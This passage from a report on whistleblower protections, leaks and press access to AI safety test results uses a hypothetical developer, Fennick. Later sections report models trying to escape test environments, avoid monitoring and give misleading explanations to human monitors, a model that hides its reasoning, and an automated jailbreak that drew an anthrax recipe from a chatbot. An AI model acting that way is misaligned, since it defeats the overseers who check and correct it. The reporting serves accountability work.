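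The requirement for a breach is a serious limit, because the AI Act doesn't require a developer to publish its safety test results. An employee therefore can't justify leaking a bad score merely by showing that the public hasn't seen it. But if Fennick had concealed the two virology scores from the AI Office, or had not properly assessed the risk they revealed, an employee in Dublin could reasonably suspect a breach. The directive also covers practices that defeat the purpose of a rule, so the employee would have some protection even if the conduct turned out not to be plainly illegal.

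#### Reporting to the AI Office

The Dublin employee would usually go to the AI Office first. It opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the case and answer questions while remaining anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). This is much better than the Office's ordinary complaints form, which requires complainants' names and contact details.

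The office should send its first replies within 14 working days and give feedback within three to six months. For example, if the employee had reported Fennick on September 1, 2026, and the office had taken no appropriate action within a three-month deadline, the employee could have gone to a newspaper in December. A serious investigation would probably count as appropriate action even if it was slow.

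An engineer in San Francisco can also send the AI Office a tip, but EU law can do little to protect them from an American employer. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* notes that American regulators also accept tips from people abroad whom they have limited power to protect. The engineer would have to rely on California's protections or, if investors were involved, on those for people who report to the SEC.

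### Going public in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a danger even if no law has been broken. They must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a danger to the health or safety of any individual. The information can also concern a crime, a failure to meet a legal obligation or an attempt to conceal such problems. The act covers many contractors and agency workers. A test showing that a model helps novices make a weapon would fit the health or safety ground well, and the worker wouldn't have to estimate the number of potential victims.

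Workers face few obstacles if they tell their employer or ask a lawyer for advice. To report to a regulator, they must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that it falls within the subjects the government has assigned to that regulator. AISI, a research body, doesn't seem to be on the government's list of regulators. The Health and Safety Executive, which deals mainly with workplace safety, takes reports on dangers to the public from people's work. That description is broad enough to include an AI test, though the government probably didn't have AI in mind. Workers can also report on the same subjects to a member of the House of Commons.

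The conditions for telling a journalist are stricter. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. They must also meet one of these conditions:

- they have already reported substantially the same information to their employer or a listed regulator;
- they reasonably believe that their employer would punish them for reporting it to either;
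- there is no listed regulator for the subject, and they reasonably believe that the employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.

If the problem is exceptionally serious, the worker doesn't have to meet any of the three conditions. A tribunal might well accept that help with biological weapons is exceptionally serious. It would look less favourably on a worker who gave the newspaper a transcript with instructions for making such a weapon, when the two scores and the memo's conclusion would have been enough.

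The act voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. However, a worker loses protection if making the disclosure is a crime. This matters for AISI's staff, because the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for civil servants to disclose certain damaging information about subjects such as security and defence.

### Contracts that kept employees quiet

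Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI worried more about their contracts than about any gap in the law. The company asked them to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he risked losing nearly $2 million. After the press reported the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from them.

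The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not illegal. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that prohibit criticism about risks;
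- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks publicly after other methods have failed.

SB 53 partly grants the second request, but its internal channel leads to the company and its directors, not to an outside organisation. The last request resembles the EU's conditions for going public, but no American law grants it.

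In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements also required staff to get the company's permission before disclosing information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so. An SEC rule bans companies from hindering people who want to report possible securities violations, and the SEC has applied it to private as well as listed companies. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. No penalty against OpenAI appears to have followed.

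#### Company policies in 2026

OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It allows staff to report problems through several internal channels, including an anonymous hotline, and recognises their right to go to government agencies. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still uses in 2026, refers employees who suspect a breach of the framework to that policy. Anthropic promised in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

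Under such promises, a person may be free to criticise a company but still have to keep its information confidential. A former Fennick employee might be allowed to say that Fennick 4 is dangerous and that the company ignored warnings, but not to reveal the two scores that would let anyone check. Companies' published policies don't appear to protect an employee who gives a journalist a confidential test result.

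Laws and codes now require more than the companies' own policies did. SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, through notices at work or in writing at least once a year, and bars them from making contracts that block the disclosures it protects. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signs of a healthy attitude to risk include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks.

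### What employees have disclosed

No formal whistleblower report seems to have made public an unpublished safety test result for a leading AI model in 2025 or 2026. Reports to regulators are confidential, so some may have led to investigations that the public doesn't know about. The California attorney general's first yearly count of such reports may give some idea of whether this has happened.

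Employees who resigned publicly have mostly given opinions rather than test results. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The warning added to pressure on lawmakers, but WLRN's account mentions no new test result. David Robinson also criticised OpenAI's safety culture when he left the company in October. These opinions are useful, but readers can't check them as they could check a test score.

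In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, not for her objections. She denied the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that this discourages current employees from speaking up. SB 53's rules on proof would make retaliation easier to prove, but probably not in her case, because child-safety concerns about a product are unlikely to meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

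In June 2024 Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tried out an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. The public learned that the companies had skipped a safety check, but not what any test had found. Kokotajlo could speak partly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's agreement.

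In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress internal documents and alleged that the company's lawyers had suppressed research on harm to children who used its virtual reality headsets. Two former researchers testified at a Senate hearing that month. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since 2022. The research didn't concern an AI model, but an American worker with an unpublished test result might also go to Congress, where legislators can hold a hearing and put the evidence on the record.

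## What journalists can obtain

A reporter has no more right than anyone else to see a private company's safety test results, but the law is more permissive about publishing results that someone else provides. If an employee leaks Fennick's two virology scores to an American newspaper, the employee may be fired and sued, but the newspaper can probably publish the scores legally.

### Publishing leaked material in the United States

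The leading case on publishing illegally obtained information is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During contract talks for Pennsylvania schoolteachers, someone illegally recorded a phone call in which the union's president spoke of going to opponents' homes to "blow off their front porches". Local media obtained the tape and made it public, and the union officials on the call sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the media because the recording contained truthful information of public concern and the journalists had played no part in making it. *A Journalist's Guide to Reporting on Information Illegally Obtained* (Clary, Griffin and colleagues), a manual from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, says the same principles will probably cover documents that a source hacked or stole.

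Courts look closely at what the reporter did before the source broke the law. A reporter may ask for documents that a source has already taken. But a federal appeals court held in 2000 that a television station could be liable because its reporter had advised a source on how to make illegal recordings. A reporter who tells a Fennick employee which files to copy therefore takes a risk that a reporter who only receives the files avoids.

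The Supreme Court declined to decide whether the rule covers trade secrets. In 2003, in a case about software for decrypting DVDs, California's highest court held that the rule doesn't cover trade secrets of no public concern. Fennick could cite that ruling if a newspaper printed Fennick's training methods, but it would struggle to argue that its model's ability to help make a biological weapon is of no public concern.

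Classified results carry the most legal risk to publish. The Justice Department has long maintained that the Espionage Act applies to journalists who obtain or publish national defence information, and Clary and colleagues note that no court has settled whether the department can prosecute them. A reporter who obtained scores from the government's classified hacking benchmark would need to consult a lawyer first.

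### Protecting the source

*Bartnicki* does not protect the person who leaks. Reporters can promise to keep a source's name secret, but the Supreme Court held in 1972 that the First Amendment does not excuse them from answering a grand jury's questions about their sources. Congress has not passed a law that would excuse them. Most states give reporters some protection, and California's is strong. In 2006 an appeals court there stopped Apple from forcing websites to reveal who had leaked its plans for an unreleased product.

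These protections are of little use if a company can find the source by questioning its own staff. In September 2026 The Information reported on a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that makes the model's reasoning harder to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called in three safety researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their Signal chats, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Some of them had been exchanging messages, reportedly disappearing ones, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. OpenAI fired all three on October 1.

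The three researchers deny being the source of the article, as Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but about a breach of trust, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not specified what they shared, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Either way, other employees will have noticed that contact with outsiders can lead to losing their jobs.

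### Confidential information in Britain

A British newspaper is in a weaker position. If it knows that a document is confidential, the company can usually sue it for publishing, even if the newspaper had nothing to do with the leak. The newspaper then has to show that the public interest justified publication.

The closest precedent for publishing safety test results is *Lion Laboratories v. Evans* (1984). Two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave the Daily Express internal papers that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish, because a faulty machine could lead to wrongful convictions. A newspaper with Fennick's scores could make much the same argument, though it would be wise to leave out anything a weapon-maker could use.

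A company can also ask a British judge for an order stopping a story before it appears. The judge must normally find that the company is likely to win at trial, but even a short delay can hurt a newspaper. American courts hardly ever grant such orders. A reporter in London who sends Fennick questions before publishing therefore gives it time to go to court, which is much less of a worry for a reporter in New York.

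Under a 1981 act, a British court can order a journalist to name a source only if this is necessary for justice, national security, or the prevention of disorder or crime. "Justice" can include a company's wish to identify a disloyal employee. But in 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had gone too far when it fined a trade journalist for protecting the source of a company's leaked business plan.

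### Asking for a missing report

Even without a leak, reporters can request public records (as New Scientist did), ask a judge to unseal a court file, or ask a developer where its report is and print the answer. When Fortune (2025) asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google replied that the model card was coming, and published it about a week after the story ran.

The method works best when the company has set its own deadline. On May 13, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that xAI had missed its deadline for the final version of its safety framework. The company published a fuller framework in August. A reporter could ask Fennick whether the report it promised in May exists yet. If Fennick answered that the report was finished but its lawyers were reviewing it, an investigator would know that the report existed and could demand it.

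Officials might not answer journalists' questions. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that when the US Commerce Department took down its announcement of the May 2026 testing agreements, spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Interviewing insiders

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Its sources were eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, and one tester called the new schedule "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

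OpenAI had committed to having specialists train a copy of a model to be as dangerous as possible, for example at biology, to see the worst it could do. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. Unlike an anonymous tester's opinion, this claim could be checked against OpenAI's own report on its o3-mini model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that the report gave such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI tested unfinished versions of models instead of the ones it released.

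OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster, that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Within a week it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the new framework. OpenAI does not seem to have promised a minimum testing time.

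Insiders can also reveal the scale of a problem. In *Scoop*, an Axios report of September 26, Mills (2026) wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to escape a test environment or avoid monitoring. Many of the incidents were not public. An OpenAI spokesperson said that people want to know AI is being developed safely and that this "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

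The much larger Axios total isn't directly comparable with the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI later admitted to California, because it covers more than one company and includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. It also doesn't come with the number of test runs. Anthropic had reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. Readers of the Axios story learned that the companies had far more incidents on file than they had described in public, but couldn't work out how often a model misbehaves.

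IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* says that Axios cited more than two dozen sources in late November. Some of them described unreleased models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". With so many sources, the general picture is probably right, but the account includes no model names, test designs or scores.

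### Obtaining documents

A document is harder for a company to dismiss than an anonymous quotation. In August 2025, Reuters published an investigation of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of internal rules for Meta's chatbots. Dawn carried the story as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The rules defined which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. They allowed the chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

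The document contained rules rather than test results, but readers need to know how a company defines failure to understand its failure rate. If graders had followed these rules, a chatbot that flirted with a child could have passed.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages on children erroneous and said the company had removed them after Reuters sent questions. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it refused to provide the updated rules. The day after publication, Senator Hawley's office (2025) released a letter demanding answers from Mark Zuckerberg.

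In 2026 The New York Times obtained messages about how OpenAI tests its models. Months before the Hugging Face hack, two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to the newspaper's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI replied that it took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for them and was strengthening its security. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to look for bias, but it had seen the messages and OpenAI's published reply did not dispute them.

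Twenty House Democrats cited the story in a letter to OpenAI on October 29. The newspaper's reporting allowed them to point out that the company had not mentioned the employees' warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

Companies sometimes leak their own documents by accident. In March 2026 Fortune found that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public because of a wrong setting in its publishing software. Draft blog posts described an unannounced model, Mythos, as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and called the posts early drafts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The public found out roughly two weeks early that the company considered the model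 dangerous, but the reported drafts contained only a general claim about its hacking skills, without the tests behind it.

### Running independent tests

Reporters can also test a product themselves. The Wall Street Journal held hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots over a period of months and reported in April 2025 that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative. After the newspaper shared its findings, however, Meta changed its products and blocked minors' accounts from sexual role-play with its main chatbot.

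A few hundred conversations are enough to show that a safeguard can fail, and anyone with an account could try to repeat the result. Meta had a fair point, though, that the conversations may not represent typical use, since the reporters were looking for failures.

Security researchers use the same method on a company's systems. In July 2026 the firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems that could have let it read employees' messages. OpenAI's security chief first complained about the researchers' approach, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. After another group reported a flaw that exposed users' chat logs, OpenAI fixed it but gave no details in its public release notes. The New York Times reported both cases and gave the public a fuller account than OpenAI had.

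Journalists can't learn a developer's own test results by testing the model themselves. A reporter who persuaded Fennick 4 to give dangerous advice would show that its safeguards fail today, but wouldn't learn that the model had exceeded two danger thresholds before its release, or what managers did about it. Newsrooms are also poorly suited to testing for biological weapons, because few reporters could tell whether a recipe would work, and they shouldn't keep one that would.

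### Access on conditions

In 2026, AISI let The New York Times watch this sort of test in a government building in London. Four members of its red team asked a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and equipment, along with a step-by-step recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons.

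Readers got an eyewitness account of a safeguard failing, which a system card rarely gives them. They could see that a model's initial refusal is little proof that its safeguards will hold. They also learned that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and that it keeps much of its research private.

But because the chatbot wasn't named, readers couldn't tell whether they used it, ask its developer for an explanation, or check later whether the developer had fixed the problem. Every developer could let the public assume the model was someone else's. AISI also chose what to show, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often its attacks succeed.

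The safety reason for withholding the name gets weaker once the developer has repaired the flaw. AISI does not always insist on anonymity, since the same article named OpenAI's newest ChatGPT when it reported that the team had extracted hacking tips from it in about six hours. A better agreement would have let the newspaper name the chatbot once the flaw was repaired or after a set number of months, much as security researchers often publish a software flaw after its maker has had time to repair it.

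Professional evaluators accept tighter conditions than this. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* described a contract that barred a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face hack, acknowledged that they had drafted and edited their report partly to avoid deterring developers from inviting outsiders in again. A newspaper that wants to visit AISI again has a similar reason to avoid offending the institute, though it can write about AISI without being let in.

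### Watchdogs that supply reporters

The Midas Project compares new models with their developers' promises, which few newsrooms have time to do. It tracks the commitments that companies made in Seoul and runs a dashboard, Watchtower, that logs changes to safety policies and alleged violations. It noticed xAI's missed deadline before Wiggers wrote about it, and it made the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex that Fortune covered in February 2026.

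The group mostly works from public documents, so a reporter can check its claims. The reporter can find the version of the policy in force on the release date, using a web archive if the company has replaced it, and compare it with the model's system card. There is a definite answer to whether a document was online on a certain day, but often not to whether a rule applied to a particular model, so the reporter also needs the company's argument. On the day it published the GPT-5.3-Codex story, Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher and changed the headline to make clear that the company disputed the allegation, as Nolan's article records.

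Checking can also catch mistakes. Gallagher writes that xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the company's threshold. That figure must be the rate of lying, because xAI's limit was on lying. An honesty rate of 49% would mean that the model lied 51% of the time and exceeded the limit.

A more serious claim in the same article is that Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anyone can check this by comparing the two documents. OpenAI made a similar split a few months later.

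The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so it has little reason to publicise reports that arrive on time. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the same rubric, which provides a partial check.

### Does coverage make companies publish?

Journalists and campaigners like to believe that press pressure works, and the order of events often seems to support them.

| Coverage | What followed | Other possible explanation |
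|---|---|---|
| Reuters' questions about Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Meta removed the passages on flirting with children | None that fits as well |
| Fortune on Google's missing model card, April 2025 | Google published it about a week later | Google had already said it was coming |
| Wiggers on xAI's overdue framework, May 2025 | xAI published a fuller version in August | xAI agreed that summer to sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code |
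| Financial Times on OpenAI's shortened tests, April 2025 | OpenAI published a new framework within a week | OpenAI had probably been drafting it for much longer |
| The Information on Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI promised extra monitoring the same day and later published a system card | SB 53 required a report at release |
| Fortune on GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | No publicly known enforcement by December | Does not apply |

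Journalists write about a missing report when it is overdue, which is also when the company is probably finishing it. If a model card takes three weeks to write, a story in the second week will seem to have prompted its publication, whether or not it did. OpenAI's model card for Deep Research also came weeks after the product's release, so Google's delay may have been fairly normal.

It is harder to tell whether press coverage changed what OpenAI disclosed about Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model would reveal less of its thinking. OpenAI's blog post the same day was vague, but the company later acknowledged in its system card a substantial drop in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). The Information's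 article may have made OpenAI more candid, or the acknowledgement may already have been in the draft. Only a draft of the card from before the article would show which happened.

Several pressures may also act on a developer at once. On October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later the company announced that METR could publish its own results. Reuters' questions may have helped, but more than 200 researchers had signed a letter demanding independence for evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive had already publicly promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control".

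In September 2026, some of the disclosures came before the press coverage. According to News' *OpenAI discloses 6 cases of AI models exhibiting ‘misaligned’ behavior* (2026), OpenAI described six cases of misbehaviour by its models on September 16, ten days before Axios reported tens of thousands. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models before The New York Times published the employees' warnings. Neither article can have caused OpenAI's earlier actions, although reporters had presumably been asking questions for some time.

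Press coverage does not always lead to a report's release. In October 2024 about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems in an exercise organised with NIST and found 139 new ways round their safeguards. NIST did not publish the study. WIRED reported the findings in 2025, along with claims by people familiar with the matter that officials had held the study back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Press reports gave the number and a few examples, but The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* described the study as still unpublished.

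Counting such cases could also understate the influence of the press, because a company that publishes on time for fear of a bad headline gives reporters no delay to write about. A proper test would record how late the report was for every major model release, then compare the releases reporters asked about with those they didn't. Even then, the two groups would differ from the start because reporters choose the most suspicious cases.

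Meta's chatbot rules remain the best evidence that a reporter's questions can change what a company does, because Meta itself said it removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. But Meta still would not publish the document. The results of its June 2025 chatbot tests also stayed private for six months after the Reuters story, until New Mexico's lawyers presented them in court.
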